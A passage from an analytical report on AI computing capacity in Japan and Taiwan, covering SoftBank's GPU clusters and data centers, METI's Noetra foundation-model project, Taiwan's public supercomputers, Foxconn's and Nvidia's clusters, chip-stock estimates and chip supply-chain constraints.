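SoftBank's first AI cluster opened in September 2023 with about 2,000 Nvidia Ampere GPUs. The company added about 4,000 GPUs from the newer Hopper generation in October 2024, according to SoftBank (2024). It added more than 4,000 B200s in July 2025 and announced that month that it had more than 10,000 GPUs in total. Its newest machines are 17 GB200 racks, which went into service on December 22, 2025, according to SoftBank's launch announcement.

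| In service | Chips added | GPUs added | Exaflops added | Total exaflops | H100-equivalents added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Ampere | about 2,000 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 700 |
| October 2024 | Hopper | about 4,000 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 4,000 |
| July 2025 | B200 | over 4,000 | 9.0 | 13.7 | 9,100 |
| December 2025 | GB200 | 1,224 | 3.1 | 16.8 | 3,100 |

SoftBank gives the totals up to July 2025, and the last row is calculated from Nvidia's stated speed for the chip. The exaflops must be dense 16-bit speeds, because 4,000 Hopper GPUs at 989 trillion operations per second each come to 4.0 exaflops. Adding the GB200 racks raises the early 2026 estimate for all of Japan's subsidized companies from about 21 exaflops to about 24. SoftBank owns roughly two-thirds of that.

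The GB200 system can expand to more than 4,000 GPUs and 10.6 exaflops, which would take about 59 racks. That would bring SoftBank's total to around 24.3 exaflops, just short of its October 2024 goal of 25.7. SoftBank (2026) mentioned the GB200 racks again in May but gave no new count, so the 1,224 figure is almost a year old. SoftBank will probably have between 17,000 and 25,000 H100-equivalents in service at the end of 2026.

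The B200s form a single cluster, named CHIE-4. SoftBank reports that in November 2025 it ranked first in Japan and fifth in the world on HPL-MxP, a supercomputer test that allows the lower-precision arithmetic AI chips handle best. SoftBank has also called it the world's largest "DGX SuperPOD with DGX B200 systems," a claim that covers only B200 clusters built to one of Nvidia's own designs. NHN's larger cluster in Seoul is about the same size.

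The state seems to be subsidizing these machines at close to the maximum rate. Since METI approved the plan in May 2024, SoftBank has added about 16.1 exaflops, almost exactly the minimum that the ¥42.1 billion award implies under METI's cost cap. If the award covers all of that capacity, the state is paying about ¥2.6 billion per exaflop. That figure would fall to about ¥1.8 billion if SoftBank fills the remaining racks without more public money.

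### SoftBank as its own first customer

SoftBank first gave the clusters to a subsidiary, SB Intuitions, which develops language models specialized in Japanese. SB Intuitions built models with about 460 billion parameters in the year to March 2025, more than the 390 billion it had planned. It then turned to Sarashina mini, a commercial model with 70 billion parameters. SoftBank also uses the GB200 racks for this work, but it set them up partly to rent dedicated GPUs to outside customers.

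SoftBank opened a test version of a general cloud service in May 2026, used it within its own group, and planned to launch it for customers in October, three years after the first cluster. The service lets several customers share the hardware to train models or send questions to finished ones.

Until late 2026, SoftBank's share of the money mostly supported one developer that SoftBank owns. METI's conditions allow this to some extent, although they also require a plan for at least 100 users. The public benefit in that period therefore depends largely on how good the Sarashina models are and how widely they are used.

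### Tomakomai and Sakai

SoftBank is building its largest data center on a 700,000-square-meter site in Tomakomai, Hokkaido. SoftBank's report on the April 2025 groundbreaking gives an expected capacity of more than 300 megawatts. Only the first building, with 50 megawatts, is due to open soon. That building costs more than ¥65 billion, of which METI was expected to pay up to ¥30 billion, according to the construction newspaper e-kensin. This subsidy is separate from the one for chips, and the two total up to ¥72 billion.

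The first building should open by March 2027. In SoftBank's *Building for the AI Era* (2026), Yuki Nishizaki, who is in charge of construction, described the project in February as 60 to 70% complete. That figure included design and the search for contractors, so the building itself was probably less far along. A construction boom in Hokkaido had made workers scarce, and SoftBank was using backup power systems in prefabricated containers to save time on site. According to a SoftBank presentation on a government website, the project should reach its full 300 megawatts in about 2029. SoftBank intends to install advanced AI hardware in Tomakomai but has not announced how many GPUs it will use.

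The second site is a former Sharp factory for television screens in Sakai, near Osaka. SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to buy it for about ¥100 billion. Reuters' *SoftBank, OpenAI to build AI data centre in Japan, Nikkei reports* described a 150-megawatt data center that would start operating in 2026 and run AI agents developed with OpenAI. McKay reported in *SoftBank Converts Old Sharp Factory into AI Hub in $676M Deal* that the site could later grow to more than 250 megawatts.

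The plan had changed by May 2026. SoftBank's *Activating AI for Society* (2026) describes a 140-megawatt data center in Sakai, next to a battery factory, with room for up to 110 exaflops of AI hardware, but gives no opening date. The telecom company KDDI already runs a separate 48-megawatt AI data center in another part of the Sharp plant. It opened in January 2026 and offers Google's Gemini model to Japanese customers, according to The Japan News' *KDDI Opens AI Data Center at Former Sharp Plant in Osaka Prefecture* (2026). Reports of an AI data center "at the Sharp plant in Sakai" can refer to either company's site.

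### The American projects

SoftBank's American projects would be much larger than everything it has in Japan. OpenAI has leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is about 70 times the power planned for Sakai. SoftBank Group and SoftBank Corp. also said they would set up a company called SB Neo in the United States to rent out AI computing from the year beginning in April 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *SoftBank targets AI cloud market with 10GW US rental plan*).

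These chips will be in the United States and use American electricity, so they don't belong in a count of computing power located in Japan. The tenant of the largest campus is also an American company. Some of the plans may change. SoftBank Group made a net loss of ¥768 billion from April to September 2026, largely because of a review of its American data center plans, according to News On Japan's *SoftBank Sees Red Over AI Data Centers*.

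### A tender for a single team

Noetra exists to carry out FRONTia, a METI project to build a Japanese multimodal foundation model. The model is meant to handle text, images, video and sound, and eventually physical properties such as heat and wear. METI wants it as a basis for "physical AI," meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and factories.

NEDO, the state agency that also pays out the cloud subsidies, accepted proposals from March 24 to April 22, 2026. Its tender rules did not allow partial bids, so each proposal had to cover basic reasoning, multimodal abilities and physical applications. For each area, the proposal needed a "development track" to build and supply the model, and an "exploratory track" for research with universities and institutes in Japan and abroad.

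By April 12, SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda had formed a company to develop high-performance AI, each taking a stake of more than 10%, according to *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*. The company's original name meant "Japan AI Foundation Model Development," according to NEDO's list of selected bidders. SoftBank and NEC were to develop the model, and Honda would be the first to use it in vehicles, according to SiliconANGLE's *Japanese tech giants launch joint venture targeting physical AI* (2026).

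Noetra won the tender together with AIST, the research institute that runs ABCI. According to NEDO's summary of the winning proposal, Noetra is responsible for development and AIST for exploration, which covers theory, component technologies and model design. The tender was open for four weeks and accepted only complete proposals. These terms favored a consortium that was already forming, and a startup or university group would have found it very hard to compete.

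### ¥387.3 billion first, perhaps ¥1 trillion in all

METI announced on June 30 that it would provide ¥387.3 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. This is the program's budget for the year to March 2027. NEDO's rules limited a single proposal to ¥383.4 billion for that year, so Noetra and AIST may receive slightly less than the announced amount. The award is still more than three times the total of METI's cloud awards in 2024.

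The often quoted ¥1 trillion is a five-year target. If the state pays all of it, about ¥613 billion remains after the first year's ¥387.3 billion, or ¥153 billion a year for the last four years. The first year is probably so expensive because the chips have to be ordered and paid for long before they arrive. TechSpot's *Japan's first national AI factory will use 27,500 GPUs* estimates that the racks for the planned data center will cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion, a range that includes the first-year amount of about $2.4 billion. It isn't clear, however, how much of the public money will go to the data center and how much to staff and rented computing.

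The later payments depend on reviews. METI's April 2026 plan provides for quarterly progress checks. Outside experts also assess the results twice a year, once before METI requests the next year's budget and once before it pays the money out. They consider the models and whether the investment still makes sense given progress elsewhere. Under NEDO's basic plan, the yearly review can end the project.

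FRONTia is a commissioned project, so the state pays for the work, whereas for the clouds it covers only a share of a company's costs. NEDO's basic plan justifies this by saying that the project needs more GPUs than any one private company in Japan could afford. It adds that foreign export rules could decide whether a market for such models exists. In return, NEDO will own the intellectual property from the development track, so no shareholder can keep the model for itself.

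Noetra has to release at least one model a year and make the trained parameters available to Japanese developers. Nvidia calls these models "open," but NEDO's summary describes publishing them within Japan, a narrower meaning than most AI developers give the word.

### The Rubin data center

Nvidia's announcement of July 16, 2026 describes a data center with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, 13,750 of Nvidia's Vera processors and a capacity of 140 megawatts. Each rack holds 72 GPUs and 36 Vera processors:

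27,500 GPUs ÷ 72 GPUs per rack ≈ 382 racks

140 megawatts ÷ 27,500 GPUs ≈ 5.1 kilowatts per GPU

That is about 370 kilowatts per rack. The figure per GPU includes its share of the power for processors, networking and cooling, and probably some reserve. A Rubin GPU in Noetra's data center would get about five times as much power as an H200 at ABCI. It would be almost nine times as fast in 8-bit calculations but only four times as fast in 16-bit ones, so by these figures the new data center would be no more efficient than ABCI for 16-bit training.

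Its 16-bit speed would be 110 exaflops. That is six and a half times the combined speed of SoftBank's clusters at the end of 2025, and nearly twice what METI expected from all the subsidized clouds by March 2028. High-speed Ethernet will connect the racks, so the GPUs should form one large cluster.

Noetra's data center is very probably the one SoftBank plans for Sakai, so adding the two plans together would count 27,500 GPUs twice. SoftBank's plan for Sakai has the same 140 megawatts and 110 exaflops, and a footnote in it says the power figure was derived from hardware "currently under development." Noetra's joint announcement with its main shareholders names no site, but in it SoftBank promises to provide AI infrastructure. *What Is "Noetra," the 44-Company Alliance Led by SoftBank?* (Hamamoto, 2026) also connects the project with a computing base in Sakai.

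### June 2028

Noetra, Sony, SoftBank, NEC and Honda jointly announced that construction of the data center should begin in April 2027 and operations in June 2028. Verdict's *Nvidia and Noetra join Japan in launching national AI infrastructure* also gave June 2028, but TechSpot wrote that neither Nvidia nor Noetra had given a firm timeline. The reports differ because Nvidia announced the project separately, without a date. June 2028 is the date to use because Noetra will build the data center, but it is still a plan, and all 27,500 GPUs are at the pledged stage.

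Fourteen months is a short time for a 140-megawatt data center. Nishizaki says a data center of Tomakomai's size usually takes about five years from concept to completion. The schedule is more believable if the site is Sakai, where SoftBank already has a factory building. Rubin chips should be easier to get by 2028 than in 2026, but they will no longer be new.

Noetra's first contract runs until March 2028, three months before the data center is due to open. NEDO will therefore have to review the project and decide whether to continue it after most of the construction is finished, but before anyone has trained a model there. It could still cancel the project then, but the state would have to find another user for a very expensive machine.

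### The model due by March 2027

Noetra plans its first model, which will handle language and reasoning, for the year ending in March 2027, more than a year before the data center opens. According to the joint announcement, Noetra will start on computers "operated by Japan-based providers", which it does not name. SoftBank is the most likely provider because it leads Noetra and owns the largest clusters. AIST could contribute time on ABCI, and Sakura or another subsidized cloud could rent GPUs to the project.

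A rough calculation suggests that these machines are sufficient. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with a trillion parameters, the size SiliconANGLE reports as the project's goal, would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations for 20 trillion tokens. At 40% of peak speed, the times are as follows:

| | SoftBank's B200 cluster | Noetra's planned data center |
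|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 9 exaflops | 110 exaflops |
| Model using all its parameters for each token | 386 days | 32 days |
| Model using 5% of them for each token | 19 days | under 2 days |

METI's first aim is to match the open models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that Japanese companies already use. Many recent open models use only a small part of their parameters at a time, and SoftBank's cluster could train one of these in a few weeks. Experiments and failed runs would take much longer than the final run. NEDO expected to sign the contract in late August 2026, which leaves about seven months, so staff and data are more likely than a lack of GPUs to cause a delay.

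The new data center matters more for the second model, due in the year to March 2029. That model should process text, images, video and audio together, and video produces far more data than text. Noetra would have about nine months to train the second model there. A third stage, planned for the year to March 2031, would add an understanding of space and physical properties.

### Pooling 44 companies

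The case for one joint project is strongest for hardware. If Noetra's 44 investors divided the 27,500 GPUs equally, each would have 625. Training the trillion-parameter model in the first row of the table would then take one company almost four years instead of a month. No Japanese company has ordered a cluster of this size on its own. The shared cluster would also still be useful even if Noetra's first models disappoint.

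The second argument is that a model for robots needs data on how real machines behave, little of which is on the web. Noetra's investors include the robot makers Fanuc and Yaskawa, several machine-tool makers, and steel, construction and drug companies. Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's president, told Asia Times that sovereign AI becomes more important when AI plays a core role in business. A manufacturer may well be more willing to share production data with a Japanese company it partly owns than with an American one.

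Buying shares in Noetra does not oblige a company to share its data, and many of the investors compete with one another. Honda is the only carmaker among the 42 participants named in the joint announcement. The list does not include Toyota or NTT, Japan's largest telecom company, which develops its own language models. Noetra will probably need data from outside the group too. In July 2026, companies that prepare industrial datasets with METI's support met to discuss working with FRONTia, according to GENIAC (2026).

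SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu, Rakuten, Preferred Networks and the startup Sakana AI also have mixed incentives, because they are investing in Noetra while building models of their own. Preferred Networks is both investing and taking part in development, according to *PFN to Participate in Noetra's Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model Project* (2026). Noetra's engineers are mostly on loan from such companies and may expect to return to them. NEDO seems to have recognized this problem, since its selection criteria covered who would make decisions, how reporting lines would work and whether the team could change its staffing during the project.

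SoftBank's position is the most delicate because it is a leading shareholder in Noetra, will provide infrastructure, and counts Noetra's president, Tamba, among its senior executives. If Noetra rents SoftBank's existing clusters, the state will pay twice for the same machines, as it may have done at Sakura. SoftBank will not necessarily overcharge, and the other shareholders have good reason to watch the price. Still, NEDO should publish what Noetra pays SoftBank, because a president with close ties to the supplier is badly placed to negotiate.

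The yearly reviews are a weaker safeguard than they look because the state has no second team to turn to. South Korea's model contest divides GPUs among several companies, which leaves each with fewer but lets the government drop a weak team and keep a strong one. Japan could have financed the same data center and let two or three teams share it, which would have kept the main advantage of pooling but given each team less computing time.

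The targets are also of little help in judging the project. As of April 2026, METI had not yet set the performance the first model must reach. One of its targets for the year to March 2031 is for 80% of state-supported companies developing physical AI to use Noetra's model. METI could nearly meet that target by requiring companies to use the model in order to receive support, even if their engineers preferred a foreign one.

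With 27,500 GPUs that start work in mid-2028, Noetra is also unlikely to catch up with American and Chinese companies in general-purpose models, let alone overtake them. The April report on the company's founding mentioned overtaking them, and by June the ministry's stated aim was to catch up. A good model for Japanese factories and robots is a more realistic goal, because it depends more on data that foreign developers lack. If METI judges Noetra mainly by general benchmarks, as its plans suggest it will in the early years, it may push the company to compete where it is least likely to succeed.

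## Taiwan: public supercomputers and clusters built by server makers

Taiwan makes nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips but keeps very few of them. TSMC, the island's largest chipmaker, manufactures Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and most competing chips, according to the Stanford report summarized in *Taiwan critical to AI hardware resilience* (Yeh, 2026). TSMC makes chips to order and doesn't own them. Nvidia pays TSMC to make its chips and sells them to its own customers, most of them American. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn then assemble many of the servers, also for foreign buyers. This position gives Taiwan some bargaining power, but Taiwanese universities still have to buy their GPUs, as universities elsewhere do.

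The government and companies in Taiwan pay for the AI hardware that stays on the island. The government runs supercomputers at a public research center, as Japan does with ABCI. The private sector is more unusual, because some of the main builders and owners of AI clusters are server makers.

### Nano 5 and its successor, Nano 4

The National Center for High-performance Computing (NCHC) runs the state's shared supercomputers. Its older AI machine, Taiwania 2, has 2,016 Nvidia V100 chips, according to a talk by two of the center's staff, 潘怡倫 and 莊家雋 (2025), which together equal only about 130 H100s. Nano 5 opened in January 2025 with H100 and H200 chips. The core count in Nano 5's TOP500 entry matches 35 servers with eight H100s each, so it has at least 280 GPUs.

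Nano 4 is the newest machine, despite having a lower number than Nano 5. The number refers to the 4-nanometer process TSMC used to make the machine's H200 chips, and NCHC plans to call the next machine Nano 3. The Chinese names are easier to follow because they end in the year. Nano 5 is 晶創25 and Nano 4 is 晶創26.

Nano 4 has 1,760 H200s and 144 Blackwell GPUs, according to TRT World's *Taiwan opens major new cloud facility, advancing island's 'sovereign AI' plan*. The H200s are in 220 servers and the Blackwells are in two GB200 racks. Nvidia had described almost the same machine in May 2025, when Harris's *NVIDIA-Powered Supercomputer to Enable Quantum Leap for Taiwan Research* listed more than 1,700 H200s and two racks. Nano 4 is equivalent to about 2,100 H100s. That is more than four-fifths of NCHC's AI computing power, but a third of ABCI 3.0's and 8% of South Korea's first state purchase.

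Shan (2026) reports in *Nano 4 supercomputer to launch in third quarter* that NCHC's director, Chang Chau-lyan, says Taiwan fell slightly behind in advanced computing because of a limited budget. The center used to put a large sum into one machine, which ranked high at first and then aged. Now it adds a machine every year so that it always has some recent chips, Chang explains in 聯合新聞網's *台灣算力大躍進 最強超級電腦「晶創26」第3季上線*. But a small budget spread over several years buys several small clusters. The largest ordinary training job at NCHC can use 1,760 GPUs, and another machine of the same size next year would not raise that limit.

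The next purchase will probably add even less AI compute. In a supplier briefing, *115 年人工智慧高速計算主機建置案公開徵求資料（RFI）說明會*, NCHC set a fixed price of NT$2.405 billion (about $80 million) for a machine with CPUs and GPUs. At the price South Korea paid for computing power in 2026, that would buy at most 2,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the money must go to the CPUs. NCHC wanted the machine finished by mid-October 2026, but on October 1 the Tainan city government's overview of local AI projects mentioned only Nano 4 at the center, so the new machine still counts as pledged.

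### Opening dates, users and charges

Reported launch dates for Nano 4 differ by up to seven months. The server maker ASUS, which built the machine with partners, announced on November 26, 2025, that it was "officially in operation" (ASUS, 2025). President Lai Ching-te opened the building on December 12. Selected users tested the machine from February 2026, and NCHC opened it to everyone on June 1 for a free trial month (NCHC, 2026). Regular paid service began on July 1. June 2026 is the right date for counting its chips as in service.

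Chang planned to divide the computing time equally among academic researchers, government bodies and industry, including small companies and startups. He wants the government's share to reduce the use of foreign AI models in public offices, where they may raise security concerns. Companies can bring their data to the center and develop a model there confidentially. He expects specialized language models for finance and defense to be a main use in 2026 and 2027.

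NCHC charges public research a reduced rate and asks commercial users to bear a reasonable share of the cost, according to 中央社's *超級電腦晶創26系統Nano4正式營運 開放算力申請* (2026). NCHC's *大學AI算力優惠方案* explains that universities also get a discount because GPUs are expensive and age quickly, and few research groups can pay for the machine rooms, electricity and permanent staff. South Korea follows a similar principle, but its universities pay nothing.

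### Targets in petaflops and megawatts

In February 2025 the cabinet set a target of 1,200 petaflops by 2029 for the public and private sectors together, according to Taipei Times (2025). The baseline of 103 petaflops in November 2024 comes from the TOP500 list, which measures 64-bit speed. The target presumably uses the same measure, which is a poor guide to AI performance.

Nano 4's H200s, for example, reached 81.55 petaflops in the test, or about 46 trillion operations per second each. Its Blackwells reached about 4.5 petaflops, or 31 trillion each. By this measure a Blackwell is a third slower than an H200, although it is two and a half times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. Taiwan could reach 1,200 petaflops with either 26,000 H200s or 38,000 Blackwells. The Blackwells would equal about 96,000 H100s, providing almost four times as much AI computing power as the H200s for the same score.

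Officials also state targets in megawatts, meaning the electricity the computers need.

| | Latest figure | Expected by 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| NCHC, petaflops | 114 | about 480 |
| Public and private, petaflops | 213 | 1,200 |
| National Science and Technology Council, megawatts | 5.1 | 23 |
| Public and private AI centers, megawatts | no comparable figure | 450 |

The council is the government body that oversees NCHC. Its power figures come from 黃皓宸 (2025) of the financial news site Anue. 聯合新聞網's *全球超級電腦榜單出爐 台灣11套系統上榜總算力破213PF* gives the current total of 213 petaflops. NCHC's *HPC and AI* estimates 280 petaflops from the program that paid for Nano 4 and 200 from a new southern site, which add up to the 480 petaflops. Lin Faa-jeng, the council's vice-chair, gave the forecast of 450 megawatts in 聯合新聞網's *AI算力用電3年增6.5倍 國科會：供電要有優先次序*.

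The two national targets imply very different amounts of computing power. Nano 4 used 2.2 megawatts during its test, so 1,200 petaflops from similar machines would take only about 33 megawatts. If Taiwan builds 450 megawatts of AI centers, it will pass the petaflop target many times over, provided the owners submit their machines to TOP500. The megawatt forecast is the better guide to AI capacity, but it depends almost entirely on companies. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 450 megawatts could power 225,000 chips, and the council's 23 megawatts would power 11,500 of them.

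### The ten AI projects and the sites in Tainan

The computing plans are part of the "Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects," which the government presented in July 2025. Lai said the state would spend more than NT$100 billion (about $3 billion) on them by 2040, according to 黃皓宸. He hoped this would attract private investment and lead to NT$15 trillion of output and 500,000 jobs. The money also has to cover AI applications and technologies such as silicon photonics. By comparison, South Korea spent about $2.4 billion on its two GPU purchases in 2025 and 2026.

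Nano 4 is in NCHC's new Cloud Computing Center in the Southern Taiwan Science Park in Tainan. The building has 15 megawatts of power. A second site, in the city's Shalun district, should open in 2029 with 120 megawatts, according to NCHC's *Realizing Sovereign AI under the New Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects* (2025). NCHC's own computers will use only 23 of the two sites' combined 135 megawatts. At Shalun, NCHC will mostly provide space and power to Taiwanese and foreign companies that bring their own machines.

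Early public spending on Shalun was small. A special budget set aside NT$180 million (about $6 million) for the AI data center there, according to the digital ministry's (數位發展部) *中央政府前瞻基礎建設計畫第5期特別預算案*. To bring in private money, the ministry also classified AI computing centers as a strategic industry in June 2026, letting insurance companies invest in them under special rules (數位發展部, 2026).

Another project is an alliance between two public bodies, NCHC and the state weather service, and five companies, which are Nvidia, AMD and Taiwan's Visionbay.ai (a Foxconn subsidiary), Ubilink.AI and WiAdvance. The alliance is supposed to match users with unused capacity, share data center space, train specialists and promote open-source software. If the matching works, it could give Taiwan something like India's pool without a subsidy, but so far NCHC has reported cooperation with only some of the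 members.

### Foxconn's 10,000 GPUs

On May 19, 2025, Foxconn announced the largest private project, a supercomputer it would build with Nvidia and the Taiwanese government. Foxconn, also known as Hon Hai, assembles electronics for other brands and is one of the main manufacturers of AI servers. Its subsidiary Big Innovation Company would own and run the machine, which would have 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Foxconn Builds AI Factory in Partnership With Taiwan and NVIDIA*. The National Science and Technology Council would invest in the machine and use it to offer cloud computing to Taiwan's technology sector. TSMC planned to use it for research and development, according to Pipeline's *Foxconn Builds AI Factory in Partnership With Taiwan and NVIDIA*.

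News reports often add that the data center will have 100 megawatts. The figure comes from Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, who told Entrepreneur that the company would build in phases and eventually reach 100 megawatts, depending on the electricity available. At 2 kilowatts each, the 10,000 GPUs need only about 20 megawatts, and 100 megawatts would be enough for around 50,000. Most plausibly, the 10,000 GPUs are an early stage and 100 megawatts is what Foxconn hopes to reach in the last one. heise online's *Nvidia and Big Innovation Company build an AI supercomputer in Taiwan* also connects the 100 megawatts with the final stage.

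Foxconn has opened much less than that. On July 31, 2026, Visionbay.ai, which is probably the same business under a new name, began renting out a 5-megawatt cluster of B300s, according to Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai subsidiary begins commercial operations of 5MW AI cluster* (2026). The company did not give the number of GPUs, but five megawatts would power about 2,500, a quarter of the 10,000. Those 2,500 would equal about 5,700 H100s, so Foxconn's first commercial cluster probably has more than twice the computing power of Nano 4.

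Foxconn may have other hardware. ASUS' cloud subsidiary, Taiwan AI Cloud, said in June 2026 that it had helped build a Foxconn AI supercomputing center. In January, Wu Tsai-yi, head of the Taiwan Research Institute, had listed a GB200-based Foxconn and Nvidia project in Kaohsiung among those still being planned or built, according to 聯合新聞網. The B300 cluster uses ordinary eight-GPU servers, so the Kaohsiung project is probably separate. Neither report gives the number of chips.

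More than 90% of the B300 cluster was in use on the day it opened because Visionbay.ai had already signed long leases, according to 聯合新聞網's *鴻海旗下亞灣超算啟用 全台最大規模的輝達 HGX B300AI 集群*. The article doesn't name the customers, who could include TSMC or the council, as the 2025 plan suggested, or foreign AI companies. If the leases cover 90% of the chips, only about 250 GPUs are left for the researchers and startups who were promised access in the original announcement.

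### Taipei-1, Nvidia's own machine

Nvidia owns a supercomputer in Taiwan called Taipei-1. It finished the machine at the end of 2023 as part of a research center that the economics ministry had attracted with a program for large foreign companies. Taipei-1 has 512 H100s and 256 L40s, a weaker chip for graphics and simulation. In return for the ministry's support, Nvidia has lent a quarter of the machine to Taiwanese users for free since July 2024, according to 經濟部's *「Taipei-1」算力第4次徵案說明會* (2025).

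The free quarter contains 128 H100s and 64 L40s. A team using the H100s has to take all 128 for six weeks. It spends the first week setting up and the last removing its data, which leaves four weeks of computing, or about 86,000 GPU-hours. That is 17 times what India's portal approves automatically. Teams with smaller projects have to apply together. The ministry planned to choose four teams for the H100s and two for the L40s in the round that began in September 2026, according to 經濟部.

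Access to Taipei-1 is a generous gift to a few experienced teams, but it doesn't amount to sovereign AI. Nvidia's headquarters manages the machine. Users must sign Nvidia's standard contracts, may not earn money with the computing time, and may not upload confidential data. Military projects are excluded, and teams need Nvidia's approval to publicize that their results came from Taipei-1's GPUs. Unless Nvidia extends the arrangement, it will end in February 2027, and Taiwanese researchers will lose access to 128 H100s, equal to about 6% of Nano 4.

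### Why a server maker runs a cluster

ASUS has helped build more of Taiwan's computing power than any other company. It and Taiwan AI Cloud helped plan and build systems that provide 165 of Taiwan's 213 petaflops on the June 2026 TOP500 list, including Nano 4, Nano 5 and a machine at Ubilink. Another server maker, Wistron, plans to finish its computing center in Shalun in the first quarter of 2027, according to Yam News' *南科串聯沙崙雙算力核心 臺南搶攻AI研發與智慧製造商機* (2026). AMD is planning a laboratory there.

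Telecom companies have a smaller role in Taiwan than in Japan, where SoftBank and KDDI own large clusters. Taiwan Mobile built the network, security and electrical systems for NCHC's center and hopes to sell the same skills to business customers, according to 聯合新聞網. Chunghwa Telecom is working with NCHC and Japan's NTT on optical links between data centers, which, like Taiwan Mobile's work, help the clusters run but add no GPUs.

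Server makers build clusters both to rent them out and to find faults in their servers before customers do. Some faults in cooling, cables or software appear only when thousands of chips work on one job for weeks. Foxconn put its B300 cluster through Nvidia's validation program, which trained real models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 and tested speed, the network and stability over long runs. Foxconn says the cluster was among the first ten in the world to pass.

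A working cluster also helps its builder sell servers. ASUS promotes Nano 4 by pointing to its efficient cooling and claims to have cut the time for setting up a cluster from weeks to days. A buyer planning to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on servers can visit a machine that already works. Such a cluster is about as useful for sales whether ASUS owns it or built it for the state. NCHC's tender for its next machine excludes foreign bidders, so ASUS or another Taiwanese supplier will gain a machine to show buyers.

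Early access to new chips is a third possible advantage, but the evidence for it is weak. Foxconn became Taiwan's first official Nvidia cloud partner, according to Foxconn (2025), and it assembles Nvidia's servers. Yet its B300 cluster opened about a year after that chip first shipped. Foxconn either had no special priority or preferred to sell the early servers to customers.

These motives lead Foxconn to make different choices from a state. NCHC reserves two-thirds of Nano 4 for researchers and public offices, who pay well below the market price. Foxconn has leased nearly all of its cluster to customers who can commit to long leases. It also plans to expand across the Asia-Pacific region, so its next cluster may not be in Taiwan. But Foxconn doesn't have to wait for a budget and can keep building as long as customers sign leases. If demand falls, it still has its server business, which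 makes it less vulnerable than Sakura, though it could also decide that its capital would earn more elsewhere.

### Counting the chips that stay

Epoch AI can use customs records to locate AI chips because factories in Taiwan package nearly all the advanced ones (商傳媒, 2026), so shipments to other countries usually appear in Taiwan's customs records. The method doesn't work for chips used in Taiwan, because a chip that goes from a packaging plant to a data center in Tainan never crosses a border.

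Subtracting exports from production instead would give an almost meaningless result. If Taiwan packaged 10 million AI chips in a year and kept 20,000, a 1% error in either production or exports would be about 100,000 chips, five times the number kept. Some chips also leave for assembly abroad and return inside servers, while others come back for assembly in Taiwan and leave again. Even a perfect count of the chips on the island would be too high, because many finished servers are in warehouses awaiting shipment at any moment.

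Adding up known machines gives a better estimate. The table lists those in service in late 2026, with each L40 counted as just under a fifth of an H100.

| Machine | Owner | AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano 4 | state | 1,760 H200, 144 Blackwell | 2,100 |
| Nano 5 | state | at least 280 H100 | 280 |
| Taiwania 2 | state | 2,016 V100 | 130 |
| Taipei-1 | Nvidia | 512 H100, 256 L40 | 560 |
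| Visionbay.ai cluster | Foxconn | about 2,500 B300, estimated from power | 5,700 |

These come to about 8,800 H100-equivalents, of which the state owns less than a third. Excluding Nano 4 and Nano 5, the systems on the TOP500 list that ASUS and its subsidiary helped build total about 70 petaflops. That would take about 1,500 Hopper GPUs or 2,200 Blackwells, equal to 1,500 to 5,600 H100s. Adding these brings Taiwan's known stock to roughly 10,000 to 14,000 H100-equivalents, less than SoftBank alone has in Japan.

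The true figure is higher. NCHC's deputy director says in 聯合新聞網's *國網中心建置超級電腦 「晶創26」登全球Top500第33名* that many owners don't submit their machines to TOP500, either because they are busy with customers or don't want to reveal their capacity. NCHC's list of operators includes GMI Cloud and several others with no published chip counts, as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Electricity use suggests that Taiwan's data centers held at most about 30,000 AI chips in January 2026. The 36 data centers had a combined load of about 60 megawatts, according to an estimate cited alongside Lin's forecast. The limit assumes that all of this power went to AI chips at 2 kilowatts each, but Lin's comments suggest that much of it went to ordinary cloud services. The estimate may miss machine rooms inside companies and factories, where TSMC, Foxconn and other manufacturers could have thousands of GPUs that appear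 in no public count.

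## Where the chips come from: Nvidia, US export rules and domestic alternatives

All four countries buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia, and US export law covers all of them. South Korean companies make much of the memory in these chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes and packages the processors. But Nvidia owns the finished GPUs and decides who gets them and when.

### From design to delivery

Naver is to install Nvidia's Rubin GPUs for the South Korean government in 2027. Nvidia designs the chip in the United States, and TSMC makes the logic die, which does the calculating. SK hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic die quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of wiring, a process called CoWoS.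 A server maker builds the GPUs into racks and ships them to South Korea, so any memory from SK hynix or Samsung will have traveled to Taiwan and back.

| Stage | Main companies | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | not a constraint |
| Logic | TSMC | newest production lines at or above planned capacity |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung, Micron | all three sold out |
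| Packaging | TSMC | tight but easing |
| Servers | Foxconn and others | ordinary memory and storage scarce and expensive |
| Allocation | Nvidia | more demand than chips |

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory replaced it later in 2025. Logic has since become scarce too. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, which make Rubin, ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025 and close to or above 100% from the end of the year. Nvidia reportedly asked for more capacity and TSMC refused. A new factory takes two to four years to build.

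Making more HBM also leaves manufacturers with less capacity for the ordinary memory that servers need, because a gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many silicon wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Some ordinary memory prices rose by more than 600% in 2025, and flash storage prices by more than 300%. This supports the South Korean ministry's explanation for the high cost of its second GPU purchase.

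### How a smaller buyer gets delayed or outbid

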